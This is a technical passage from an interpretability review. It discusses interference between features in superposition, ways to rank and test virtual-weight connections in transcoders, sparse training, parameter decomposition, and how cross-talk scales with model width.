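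Another approach is to count the weights that account for most of the help. In the random sample, the most helpful 2.43% of weights accounted for 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and 13.6% accounted for 99%. The same percentages of the whole model's weights would be about 8 million and 45 million. Even 8 million is nearly three times the number of original parameters, though interpretable connections might still be easier to understand than those parameters.

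The estimate that 2.43% of weights are enough to reach 90% is too uncertain to justify two decimal places, because 2.43% of the sample is only 189 weights. The sample included about one weight in every 43,000, so it probably missed all of the 10,000 most helpful ones. If those weights carry a large part of the total, fewer than 2.43% would be enough to reach 90%. Like loss gain, the calculation adds up effects measured one at a time.

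The shares still limit how much a better ranking could help. Removing the least effective 70% of the weights at once raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, so ranking by effectiveness already identifies many of the weights that can be removed with little harm. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* concludes that a better ranking would probably not produce a much sparser model, and that choosing different units is more promising.

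### What carries over to deeper models

Removing a feature's direct connection to a logit in a deep model still leaves every other feature unchanged, so both formulas apply to these connections as long as the final normalisation stays fixed. Researchers could use the formulas on a model such as Claude 3.5 Haiku to test whether the largest direct weights from a feature to the output are helpful.

A connection between two features in the middle of a deep model is harder to score. Its effect passes through every later layer, where it can switch other features on or off and change what the heads attend to. No short formula gives the resulting change in loss, so each test requires running the rest of the model again.

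A simpler experiment, which suppresses the source feature and checks whether the target's activation falls, does not avoid this problem. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the fall is nearly guaranteed when attention patterns are frozen, because the intervention measures the same linear connection that the virtual weight describes. An interference weight between two active features would pass the test as easily as a working connection. Only the later effects on other features and on the output provide new information.

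Their broader tests of these later effects were fairly encouraging. Over 20 prompts in 18L, they estimated how much each feature influences later ones through all the paths in the prompt's graph, then removed the features one at a time and measured the effects. The rank correlation between the estimated and measured effects was 0.72. This supports using graphs to choose what to test, although it concerns the total influence of one feature on another rather than single connections.

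Errors in the transcoder are also a bigger problem in deeper models than in the tiny model, which has only one MLP layer to approximate. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed both 18L and its transcoder version in the same way, the responses were reasonably similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity (the overlap after scaling both to length one) of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. In a deep model, a connection could therefore help the transcoder version without doing anything comparable in the original.

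Scale also makes random sampling much less useful. If the 450 trillion connections in the largest Haiku dictionary contributed equally to an improvement of 10 nats, each would contribute about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ nats. A few thousand connections drawn at random would probably all have effects too small to measure, so a sample has to favour connections that rank highly on a score that is easier to compute.

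Numerical noise can make measurements of weak effects misleading. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed individual MLP parameters from four other transformers, including Pythia-70m, a small conventional language model. Each of these ordinary parameters affects many virtual weights at once. The loss changed by amounts ranging from above 10⁻³ nats to below 10⁻⁶, where numerical noise dominated the measurement. The average share of a virtual weight in the tiny model, 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, is far below that level. For logit weights, the exact formula helps because it calculates the small change directly instead of subtracting two nearly equal losses.

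Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also asked whether a short rule could describe when each parameter matters. A language model examined the tokens most affected by removing the parameter and wrote candidate rules, such as "the current token is a delimiter". The researchers accepted a rule if keeping the parameter only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the performance lost by removing it everywhere, and keeping it only where the rule did not apply recovered at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of all tokens, because otherwise a rule that applied to every token would pass.

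In Pythia-70m, 12.0% of the sampled parameters passed on the text used to write the rules, and 5.0% passed on new text. When the researchers required consistent results over ten further pieces of text, only 0.4% passed. Relying on the first test alone would have given thirty times as many interpretable parameters as the stricter test supported. About half of the variation between parameters' scores came from the choice of text rather than from the parameters.

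Rankings that take little computation can still provide some information about large models. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner used TWERA to list the later features to which a given feature connects. Two features in their example responded to the word "green" and promoted green-related tokens. The first connected to features for hexadecimal colour codes, and the second to features for naming colours. When a prompt asked for the colour of grass, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from green to red. Suppressing the first did not change that answer, but it did change the answer to a question about green's hexadecimal code.

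They then tested the idea on ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer when suppressed, and Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the features by how likely each was to be that one. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.457 when given only examples of text that activated the features. Adding the tokens that each feature promotes directly improved the score to 0.446, and adding the TWERA list instead improved it to 0.381. With all three, the score was 0.355.

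The gain is modest and comes from ten groups, and the comparison tested descriptions of whole features rather than individual connections. It also didn't include a ranking by joint activity alone as a control. Still, it measured the effect on the model's answers, which is a stricter test than checking whether the listed connections look sensible.

Anthropic may not extend the full measurements to larger models soon. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term goal of decomposing networks completely to work likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

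### An order of work

For someone with a transcoder and a table too large to test completely, these results suggest the following procedure:

1. **Rank every connection with a score that takes little computation.** Use Fisher effectiveness for connections to the output. For connections between features, use ERA or TWERA, and compare the result with a ranking by joint activity alone. Search for inhibition separately by calculating which inactive features would switch on without a given negative connection.

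2. **Choose the smallest effect that matters before measuring anything.** It might be a fixed fraction of the model's total improvement over guessing. Dividing 8 by a connection's effectiveness gives a first estimate of how many tokens its test will need. If the answer is more text than one can afford, the connection's sign will probably remain unknown.

3. **Remove a sample of connections one at a time and measure the loss.** Sample heavily from the top of the ranking, and include some from the middle and bottom to see what the ranking misses. If 90 out of 100 randomly chosen connections from the top 10,000 turn out to be helpful, the true share in that group is probably between 83% and 94%.

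4. **Repeat the measurements on text that played no part in choosing the connections.** Include the kinds of input that the analysis is meant to cover.

5. **Report the uncertain connections as a separate group.** Give the number that are helpful, harmful, practically zero and undecided, together with the minimum effect and the amount of text. Counting undecided connections as interference would make the model look simpler than the evidence shows.

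## Training for few connections, or changing the units

Even a good ranking can leave more connections than anyone could read. In the tiny transformer, the weights that supply 90% of the total help would number about 8 million. To get fewer connections, some researchers train transcoders to use few of them, some train the network itself with few weights, and others describe the computation in different units. Depending on the method, interference may disappear from the network, disappear only from the description, or appear somewhere else.

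### Learning which connections to keep

An ordinary transcoder learns its features without regard to the connections between them. A sparsely connected transcoder learns the features and connections together, so training can change a feature's direction if that lets the feature work with fewer inputs.

A researcher tried this on the six-layer model Pythia-70m, with a cross-layer transcoder for each MLP layer and a sparse autoencoder for each attention layer. These dictionaries run in two modes. In the ordinary mode, they read the model's real activations. In the sparse mode, a feature gets its input from earlier features:

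target activation = σ(the sum, over earlier features, of mask × virtual weight × source activation)

Here σ is the function that sets weak inputs to zero. The mask is 0 or 1 for each connection and stays the same for every input. The sparse mode still takes its attention patterns and normalisation from the original model.

A choice between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in a setting usually doesn't change the choice. Training therefore stores a number between 0 and 1 for each connection and rounds it. The forward calculation uses the rounded number, while the gradient is calculated as if the number had not been rounded. This is called a straight-through estimator.

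The loss has four terms:

1. the error of the ordinary mode in reconstructing the layers' outputs
2. the error of the sparse mode on the same task
3. the difference between the two modes
4. a penalty that pushes the mask towards zero.

The first term keeps training stable, since errors in the early layers of the sparse mode would otherwise corrupt the input to every later layer. The third discourages the sparse mode from reproducing the right outputs through its own mechanism. Together, the terms should remove large weights between features that are never active at the same time, because those weights are penalized and don't help reconstruction. A negative weight that keeps a feature off can remain, although ERA and TWERA would give it a score of zero.

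The mask also lets the transcoder copy every feature exactly, however few dimensions the model has, which the model cannot do because its features interfere with each other. For example, when three features at 120 degrees in a plane are all active at strength 1, the real network returns readouts of 0, 0, 0, but deleting the six unwanted entries from the table gives 1, 1, 1. The loss discourages such differences, but only on the kinds of text used in training.

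The results on Pythia-70m were inconclusive. Reconstruction error fell as the transcoders used more connections, but it was high even with every connection allowed. The sparse mode leaves out each dictionary's reconstruction errors, and the resulting mistakes build up from layer to layer. Many features were also dead, meaning they never activated on about a million tokens of test text. Ordinary dictionaries trained in the same way had a similar number of dead features, so sparse connections were probably not the main cause, though even more features were dead in the sparse mode.

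The researcher looked most closely at a run with a median of about 100 connections per live feature. One feature, which responded to capitalised words after "of", had 169 connections. Many of the features and connections made sense, though at least one feature had no discernible pattern. The researcher doubted that the connections were more informative than the largest virtual weights of an ordinary dictionary, but had not compared them. A list of 100 inputs is still long, and the researcher expected an obvious gain only with fewer than about 20.

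The count of 100 also excludes the token embeddings, which every feature could still read directly, without a mask. An unknown part of each feature's input was therefore missing from its list of connections, and the method leaves interference in that part uncounted instead of removing it.

The mask needs an entry for every pair of features, so storing it becomes a problem in larger models. One proposed remedy is to keep only 1,000 candidate connections per feature, chosen by which features are active together. For 30 million features, that would mean 30 billion entries instead of 450 trillion. However, a feature that always succeeds in inhibiting another is never active together with it, so this method would discard their connection before training, even if it is useful.

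### Penalising connections without deleting them

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted one sparse autoencoder to the input of an MLP layer and another to its output. They then measured how much each output feature would change for a small change in each input feature. The table of these rates is called the Jacobian. Their training minimises

input reconstruction error + output reconstruction error + λ × the average size of the Jacobian's entries

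where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The average covers only the pairs that are active on the current token. With *k* = 32 active features on each side, there are 1,024 pairs, compared with about a billion in a full table for two dictionaries of 32,000 features. This saving makes the method affordable, and training the pair takes only about twice as long as training one ordinary autoencoder.

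On Pythia-410m, a λ of about 0.5 greatly reduced the number of large entries and made the model's predictions only slightly worse than ordinary autoencoders did. The Jacobian describes the effect of small changes, so it could miss the effect of a large one. Farnik and colleagues checked this by subtracting 1 from input features whose median activation was 2.5. In 97.7% of pairs, the Jacobian predicted the size of the resulting change almost exactly.

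They also ran the method on a copy of the model with random weights. The trained model's Jacobian was sparser, and the penalty increased its sparsity more. The sparsity therefore reflects something the model learned and isn't only a product of the penalty.

This method doesn't produce exact zeros, so the number of connections depends on a threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, an output feature might have 32 input weights of magnitude 0.009 and be counted as having no connections. If those weights had the same sign and each input had an activation of 2.5, the inputs would together have a noticeable effect of 0.72. The important inputs can also differ from token to token, so an output feature might depend on three inputs at a time but on thousands across a body of text.

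The MLP's weights stay the same. If its connections look sparser with new features, some of the connections between the old features came from the choice of features. The method removes those connections by choosing better features, and pushes many of the rest below the threshold. It gives no information about pairs of features that are never active together, because the penalty doesn't include them. It also covers only one MLP layer at a time.

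### Networks with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed the network itself. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights allowed, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

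These networks can be analyzed without a feature dictionary because the units are the network's own neurons, attention channels and residual-stream channels (single coordinates of the stream). A connection is a nonzero weight. A neuron can read a concept with one weight if the concept occupies one channel, but needs ten if it is spread over ten channels. Limiting the number of nonzero weights therefore discourages spreading concepts across channels.

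Sparse vectors also make many virtual weights exactly zero. If a write vector and a read vector each use four of 2,048 channels, chosen at random, they share no channel 99.2% of the time, and the virtual weight between them is then zero. But when they do share one channel, and every nonzero entry is 1/2 or −1/2, their overlap is 1/4 or −1/4. The squared overlap averaged over all pairs is therefore still 1/2,048, the same as for random dense directions.

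So if the number of features stays far above the number of dimensions, sparsity only concentrates interference in fewer pairs. To remove it, the network has to store fewer features relative to its width. This may be partly why sparse networks perform worse at a given size. It also fits Gao and colleagues' finding that widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its performance and its interpretability.

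Their models also contain one dense table with a separate number for every pair of current token and next token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. It avoids the bottleneck that caused the tiny transformer's "utions" mistake, but uses many more parameters.

Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss on each of 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. They learned a mask that selected which units to keep, and replaced the activation of every deleted unit with its average. The sparse models' circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of dense models with the same overall loss on code.

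One circuit, with 12 units and 9 connections, determines whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit, so Gao and colleagues think someone could trace this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

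A circuit for nested lists is harder to isolate. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The circuit averages an open-bracket signal over the preceding text, and a later head uses the average to determine whether to close one list or two. This explanation implies that a very long list should dilute the average, and Gao and colleagues found that the full model does fail on long nested lists, as do dense models of similar ability.

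Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as equally capable dense models. They also had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. In more complex tasks, some concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions.

To study existing dense models, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's quotation-mark channel from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line should end in a colon. These experiments show that some of the sparse model's units correspond to something in the dense model, but the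 dense model still has all of its interference.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim applied their test of short rules to one of these sparse models. They found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights each had an interpretable role, a far larger fraction than in dense models. This evidence is useful because it does not depend on finding a small circuit for a chosen task.

### Small circuits that misdescribe the network

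In February 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program published a replication with models trained on simple stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model, and the circuits looked interpretable. On the third task, only some of the sparse models did better. The researcher also found four signs that the pruned circuits did not show what the full models were doing.

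The first came from a nonsense version of a task in which the model chooses "he" or "she" to match a name. In the nonsense version, the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit with over 95% accuracy, using about 30 units compared with about 10 for the real task. There was no reason for the full model to contain a mechanism for the nonsense task, so pruning must have assembled one from parts that do other things.

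Another problem was that the pruned circuit lost an attention pattern. In the full model, one head attended from the last word back to the name, but the pruned circuit attended equally to every word. It still worked because the remaining units carried a strong signal only at names, but anyone reading it would miss how the full model finds the name.

Some units also had different roles in the pruned circuit and the full model. One was negative for female names in the pruned circuit and positive for male names in the full model. Another seemed to detect questions after pruning, but its activity in the full model did not distinguish questions from statements.

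The last sign was poor generalisation. The prompts had the form "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the correct next word is "him". The two people had different genders in every prompt used for pruning, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The researcher pruned the same model 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, although the full model was correct about 81% of the time.

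These results count against the pruning method, not sparse training. The researcher also replaced deleted activations with zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Zeros usually give smaller circuits, but the researcher thought that averages might have been more faithful. Normalisation adds to the problem because deleting units shortens the residual stream's vector and normalisation then scales it up, so a few remaining units can have a much larger effect than in the full model. When the researcher fixed the scale at its original value, the circuits became much larger.

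Sparse training really does remove connections from a network. Pruning can then hide many of those that remain, including ones that matter.

### The same computation in different units

Sometimes a long list of connections contains no interference at all. Consider an invented model of word order with 10 determiners (such as "the"), 1,000 adjectives, 2,000 nouns and 1,000 verbs. It raises the logit of a possible next word according to four rules:

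| Current word | Possible next word | Amount added | Word-to-word weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | Adjective | 1 | 10,000 |
| Determiner | Noun | 2 | 20,000 |
| Adjective | Noun | 2 | 2,000,000 |
| Noun | Verb | 1.5 | 2,000,000 |

In a table of connections between words, this model has 4.03 million nonzero weights. All of them are useful, so we couldn't justify deleting most of them, however we ranked them. If the units are parts of speech instead, there are four connections between units, plus 3,010 from current words and 4,000 to next words to record which words belong to each part of speech. The total is 7,014, and the predictions are exactly the same.

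The table of words has only three different kinds of nonzero row, so it has rank 3 and can pass through three dimensions without error. The millions of weights come from describing a simple computation one word at a time, not from a lack of dimensions.

Real language has exceptions, such as adjectives that rarely come before a noun, and each exception needs its own connection. The best units would therefore include some broad categories and some individual words. Feature dictionaries handle this mix badly. A later feature may depend only on whether the text mentions an animal, but a dictionary with separate features for elephants, lizards and cats gives it hundreds of inputs. Adding an "animal" feature makes the reconstruction worse when "animal" and "elephant" are both active, because the dictionary counts the shared part of their meaning twice.

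### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition looks for units in the network's weights instead of its activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which the company Goodfire published in May 2026.

Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents. Each one reads how much of the input lies along one direction and writes that amount along another. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting up a matrix, gives parts of the same form, but its read directions are at right angles to one another, and so are its write directions, so it cannot give more parts than the matrix has dimensions. They allow more subcomponents than that, so that different ones can serve features in superposition. A remainder term makes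 the sum exact.

A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training penalises both high importance values and changes to the model's output. If a subcomponent's importance is 0, it should be possible to remove it wholly or partly, in any combination with other unimportant ones, while preserving the output. Training tests this with random combinations and with combinations that an optimiser selects to damage the output as much as possible.

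The output must be right whichever combination of unneeded subcomponents is left on. Without this requirement, a decomposition could have a separate subcomponent for every training example, each giving the right output when it is the only one left on. Each example would need only one subcomponent, but none of the subcomponents would describe the model. The requirement prevents this because leaving on some of the subcomponents for other examples would spoil the output.

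The decomposition had 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were ever important. An average of 205 were needed per token. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times that of the main decomposition, the number in use stayed roughly the same. Shi and colleagues note that the number of live transcoder features in the same comparison grew with dictionary size. The subcomponents therefore depend less than transcoder features on the researcher's choice of size.

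They also apply to attention, which transcoders do not explain. In the second layer, 15 live subcomponents help determine a token's query and 48 its key. That makes 720 pairs, few enough to plot them all for every head. The strongest pair makes tokens attend to the ones just before them, and it works across several heads.

The description is still approximate. With only the important subcomponents left on, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, about the same as the original model's loss after 12% of its training. For a given number of active units, the decomposition lost less accuracy than transcoders trained in the standard way, but this advantage disappeared when both methods had the same training objective.

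Bushnaq and colleagues also found that small circuits can mislead. Their model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". Ordinary pruning left six subcomponents, which raised the probability to 0.895. But when the optimiser turned some of the removed subcomponents back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six were enough to produce "her", but not to suppress the parts of the model that favour other words. Pruning against such combinations left 150 subcomponents, which still gave "her" a probability of 0.443 in the worst case that the optimiser found.

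### How subcomponents interfere

Subcomponents in different layers connect through the residual stream, which has 768 dimensions in this model. The direct connection between two of them is therefore a virtual weight, and for unrelated directions of length one its standard deviation is 1/√768, or about 0.036. With thousands of live subcomponents, nearly every such pair will have a nonzero connection.

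Interference can also occur inside one matrix. Suppose a matrix simply passes on a two-dimensional vector, and we split it into three subcomponents, one for each of the directions *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ at 120 degrees. Each reads along its own direction and writes two-thirds of the result back. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, then:

| Subcomponent | Amount it reads | What it writes |
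|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2/3 × *w*₁ |
| Second | −1/2 | −1/3 × *w*₂ |
| Third | −1/2 | −1/3 × *w*₃ |

Since *w*₂ and *w*₃ sum to −*w*₁, the last two rows contribute 1/3 × *w*₁, and the total is *w*₁. The second and third features are inactive, but their subcomponents supply a third of the output. Removing one of these subcomponents reduces the readout of the first feature from 1 to 5/6, and removing both reduces it to 2/3. Whether we call the subcomponents unimportant depends on how much error we accept.

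Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that superposition makes subcomponents interact even when the interaction doesn't matter for the output, so they estimate each subcomponent's importance separately for every token. An analyst then has to trust a trained estimate of which subcomponents can be ignored on each token, instead of deciding which virtual weights between features are real.

That estimate is only partly reliable. Removing supposedly unimportant subcomponents changed the model's output by a KL divergence of 0.83 nats after a 20-step search for a damaging combination, and by 40.2 nats after a 320-step search.

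Requiring complete robustness may be too strict, because the optimiser can find removals that make interference add up when it would normally cancel. Suppose 10,000 subcomponents with no real role on a token each shift its logit by 0.01, half of them up and half down. Removing a random half typically changes the logit by about 0.5, but removing all those that push it down raises it by 50. Bushnaq and colleagues have no firm rule for how much robustness to require, but they suggest basing it on the changes that people are likely to make to the model in practice.

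The assumption that mechanisms add up in the weights is also open to doubt. In the earlier example, a single weight of 2 doubles two features. A decomposition whose parts must add up to that weight can have one shared subcomponent, or two that are each too weak to double their feature, but not two complete mechanisms.

Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether parameter decomposition separates intended connections from interference in a network where both are known. The 128-feature network of Olah and colleagues would be a suitable test case, because its designers chose every real connection.

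## Adding up the small connections on ordinary inputs

Sparse training and new units are both meant to leave fewer connections to read. A simpler option is to keep the table and ignore its small connections, but this is safe only if their combined effect is small. On ordinary inputs, meaning text like the training data, that effect depends mainly on how many features are active at once and how much their contributions cancel.

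### Cross-talk from the active features

An inactive feature adds nothing to the activation vector, so it causes no cross-talk. Suppose *k* features are active with strength 1 and their directions are random. The readout of any other feature then picks up *k* overlaps, each with a standard deviation of 1/√*m*. Positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. Their variances add to *k*/*m*, so their sum has a standard deviation of √(*k*/*m*).

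With 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions, the typical cross-talk is 10/64, or about 0.16 of the signal. It doesn't depend on *n*, the number of stored features. A dictionary of 30 million features has far more nonzero connections than one of a million, but a typical readout picks up no more cross-talk if the same number of features are active.

If the features have different strengths, the sum of their squared activations replaces *k*. One feature at strength 10 contributes as much variance as 100 features at strength 1. Raising one of the 100 active features from strength 1 to strength 10 would increase the cross-talk from 0.16 to 0.22.

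The result depends heavily on cancellation. Suppose all 100 overlaps have the typical size of 1/64:

| Positive overlaps | Negative overlaps | Total cross-talk |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 55 | 45 | 0.16 |
| 60 | 40 | 0.31 |
| 75 | 25 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0 | 1.56 |

If the signs are random, an imbalance like the one in the second row is typical, but 60 or more positive overlaps occur only about 3% of the time. In the last row, the cross-talk is larger than the signal.

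No single input can make every readout this large. If the feature directions are spread evenly over the dimensions, the average squared readout across all features is the squared length of the activation vector divided by *m*. For 100 active features at nearly right angles to each other, that is 100/4,096. A readout of 1.56 has a square 100 times as large, so at most one feature in 100 can have a readout that large on the same input, or 10,000 out of a million.

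The length of the activation vector therefore sets the general level of cross-talk. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact distribution for random directions. Given the activation vector, the readouts of the inactive features are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation equal to the vector's length divided by √*m*. If the active features overlap positively, the vector is longer and every inactive feature's readout is noisier.

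Overlaps that agree in sign do less harm if they agree in the same way on every input. Suppose one feature has an overlap of +1/64 with all the others, and the number of active features is usually between 90 and 110. Its cross-talk is then usually between 1.4 and 1.7, and a bias of −1.56 removes most of it. Cross-talk is harder to remove when a feature's overlaps with the active features agree in sign on some inputs and cancel on others.

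In ordinary text, such agreement most likely arises because related features occur together. Prieto and colleagues found that interference between related features often helps, so much of the aligned cross-talk on familiar text may be useful.

In the worst of the 40 trained matrices that Borobia and colleagues tested, the mean squared cross-talk was 20% above the floor, which would raise the 0.16 in the example to 0.17. They also calculated how many features can be active before at least one feature can't be reliably detected by any linear readout with a threshold, given the worst combination of active features and strengths. All 40 matrices reached this point with 4 to 40 fewer active features than random matrices of the same shape. The difference is therefore small for typical inputs and more serious in the worst case.

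### A million readouts at once

Cross-talk of 0.16 would rarely change a single yes-or-no decision, but a network with a million features makes a million of them. Suppose 100 features are active at strength 1, and the network counts a feature as active if its readout exceeds a threshold. The normal distribution gives these expected errors:

| Threshold | Inactive features counted as active | Active features missed |
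|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 687 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 62 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.15 | 10 |

No threshold makes both kinds of error rare. At a threshold of 0.5, false positives outnumber active features by almost seven to one, even though each readout is wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

Li and colleagues calculated the width needed for all the decisions to be right with high probability. It grows in proportion to *k* log *n*, so the number of stored features matters here, but only logarithmically. In the example, the highest readout among the inactive features is typically 4.75 standard deviations above 0, and the lowest among the 100 active ones is 2.33 standard deviations below 1. A threshold can separate the two groups if the sum of these distances, 7.08 standard deviations, is less than 1. *m* must therefore exceed about 50 × *k*, or 5,000 dimensions instead of 4,096.

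Computing new features from the stored ones requires more dimensions. For example, a network might have one output for every pair of features, which should be on only if both are active. The network adds the two features' readouts and applies a threshold between 1 and 2. The lowest sum when both features are active is about 2 minus 4.65 standard deviations, and the highest sum when only one is active is about 1 plus 7.08 standard deviations. Separating these two sums takes about 14,000 dimensions.

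These errors come in clusters, because an unusually high readout for one feature affects every pair that includes it. Li and colleagues show that the average number of errors can be large even when almost every input has none. When there are many features and few are active, keeping the average near zero takes about twice as many dimensions as getting all the outputs right on nearly every input. An average over ordinary text can therefore hide a few inputs on which many outputs fail.

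A language model can still predict well despite many wrong decisions, so a more direct test is to remove the small connections and measure the loss.

### Removing the weak connections together

A researcher trained sparsely connected transcoders on Pythia-70m partly because they expected small connections to matter. In an ordinary dictionary, each feature depends slightly on many earlier features. The researcher pointed out that these weak connections can add up to a large effect, but did not measure the total.

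*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* provides a measurement of this kind for its one-layer transformer. The researchers removed virtual weights in order of effectiveness, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text that they had not used to calculate the scores:

| Share of virtual weights removed | Rise in loss, in nats | Share of the model's 4.94-nat improvement over guessing |
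|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.00015 | 0.003% |
| 70% | 0.011 | 0.2% |
| 85% | 0.070 | 1.4% |

So removing about 232 million connections together worsened performance by 0.011 nats. Performance was much worse when only 1% of the weights remained, which is roughly the number of parameters in the original model.

These connections had the weakest effects, but not always the smallest weights. Removing the connections with the smallest weights first did far more damage at every level of removal. One can ignore most of this model's table on ordinary text, but only after measuring the connections' effects.

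The experiment also gives some evidence on whether the small effects cancel. Effectiveness depends on the square of the change to the model's output scores. If the changes from different connections are unrelated, their joint effectiveness should equal the sum of their separate values, just as variances add. If the changes tend to point in the same direction, the joint effect should be larger.

The experiment's cut-offs limit this sum. Each of the first 45% of the weights had an effectiveness below 9.1 × 10⁻¹² nats. The limit was 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats for the next 25% and 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats for the next 15%. Multiplying each limit by the number of weights in its group and adding the results gives at most 0.052 nats, or 1% of the effectiveness of all the weights in the model. Removing the three groups together raised the loss by 0.070 nats, at least a third more than the sum of the weights' separate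 effects.

This suggests that the small effects agree slightly more often than unrelated ones would. Another possible cause is that loss and effectiveness are different quantities, which match only if the model's probabilities are well calibrated. Given the cut-offs, the separate effects sum to at least 0.007 nats, so the joint effect was at most about ten times that sum.

The loss rose at all three levels of removal, so the weakest connections in the transformer seem to be slightly useful as a group. If they had been mainly harmful, removing them should have lowered the loss, as removing some interference weights did in the toy network that Arora and colleagues tested.

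If the expected large total effect was on the model's predictions, this result contradicts that expectation. But removing a feature's weak connections could still change its activation considerably, while other features keep the predictions almost the same. Explaining exactly how active a feature is may therefore require connections whose removal barely changes the loss.

### How much help and harm the connections do

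Removing many weights at once shows only the net effect of the helpful and harmful ones. The researchers also removed each of 7,765 randomly sampled weights on its own and measured the change in loss, so the helpful and harmful effects in that sample can be totaled separately.

Scaling up the totals requires a uniform sample. The researchers describe this one as a random sample of the whole population, but about 13% of its weights had exactly zero helpfulness, which is odd because only 4.8% of all weights have zero effectiveness. Rounding may have turned very small changes in loss into zeros, which would barely affect the totals.

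The sample contains one weight in every 42,672. Multiplying its totals by that number gives a rough estimate for the whole model, which the researchers did not calculate themselves:

| | Sum over the sample, in nats | Scaled to 331 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Help | 0.000144 | 6.1 |
| Harm | 0.0000112 | 0.5 |

The total harm is about 8% of the total help. The sample contains almost as many harmful weights as helpful ones, but the average harmful weight has only about a tenth of the effect of the average helpful one. The interference floor therefore consists of over a hundred million harmful connections that each do very little.

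The scaled figures have large errors. Only 189 of the sampled weights supply 90% of the help, so sampling a few more or fewer strong weights would have changed the total considerably. Measurement noise also inflates the total for harm. If a weight has no effect, its measured helpfulness will still be slightly above or below zero, and every value below zero adds to that total.

Even with perfect measurements, the effects of removing single connections may not add up to the effect of removing them together. Suppose a feature switches on when its input exceeds 1, and two connections each supply 0.6. Removing either one switches the feature off, so each gets credit for the feature's full benefit, and adding their scores counts that benefit twice. If each connection supplied 1.2 instead, removing either one would leave the feature on, and both scores could be close to zero even though the feature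 needs at least one of them.

The 6.1 nats of help exceed the 4.94 nats by which the whole model improves on guessing. Either double counting or sampling error would explain the excess.

For the same reason, deleting every harmful weight might not lower the loss by 0.5 nats. Other connections partly compensate for the harmful ones. For example, the large weight from "IN" to "utions" would do more harm without the paths that oppose it.

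### Interference and the scaling of language models

The damage from harmful connections in one model is different from the damage from having too few dimensions. A narrow network may learn inaccurate values for its useful weights, or biases that suppress noise but also weaken real signals. Deleting interference weights afterwards does not fix these problems, so measuring their effect requires comparing networks of different widths.

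Liu and colleagues did this with versions of Elhage and colleagues' toy network. They gave each version 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions, and used three patterns of feature frequency. They adjusted the training penalty on weights to control how much superposition developed.

With little superposition, the networks stored the most frequent features and ignored the rest, so the loss depended on how often the ignored features appeared. With strong superposition, the networks stored all the features, and the loss came from their overlaps. This loss fell roughly as 1/*m* for all three frequency patterns. In smaller networks of the same kind, the loss was also roughly proportional to the average number of active features. Both results fit the cross-talk rule, because the square of √(*k*/*m*) is *k*/*m*.

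Positive and negative contributions can cancel within one readout, but this does not remove the total error, because the squared errors of different readouts can only add up.

Liu and colleagues give a similar argument for language models, which use a different loss. Suppose the final activation vector points exactly along the direction of the correct next token. Every other token gets a small score from its overlap with that direction, and the model exponentiates the scores to calculate probabilities. Overlaps of +0.1 and −0.1 multiply the terms for two wrong tokens by 1.105 and 0.905. The average is 1.005, so the two terms together grow by 0.5% even though the overlaps sum to zero. This growth is half the squared overlap, and the squared overlap falls as 1/*m*.

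They then fitted the losses of the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia models as the sum of a part that depends on the width *m* and a part that does not. The width-dependent part fell as *m* to the power −0.91, with an uncertainty of 0.04, so doubling the width would reduce it to about 53%. An indirect estimate from the published scaling law for DeepMind's Chinchilla models gave an exponent of −0.88.

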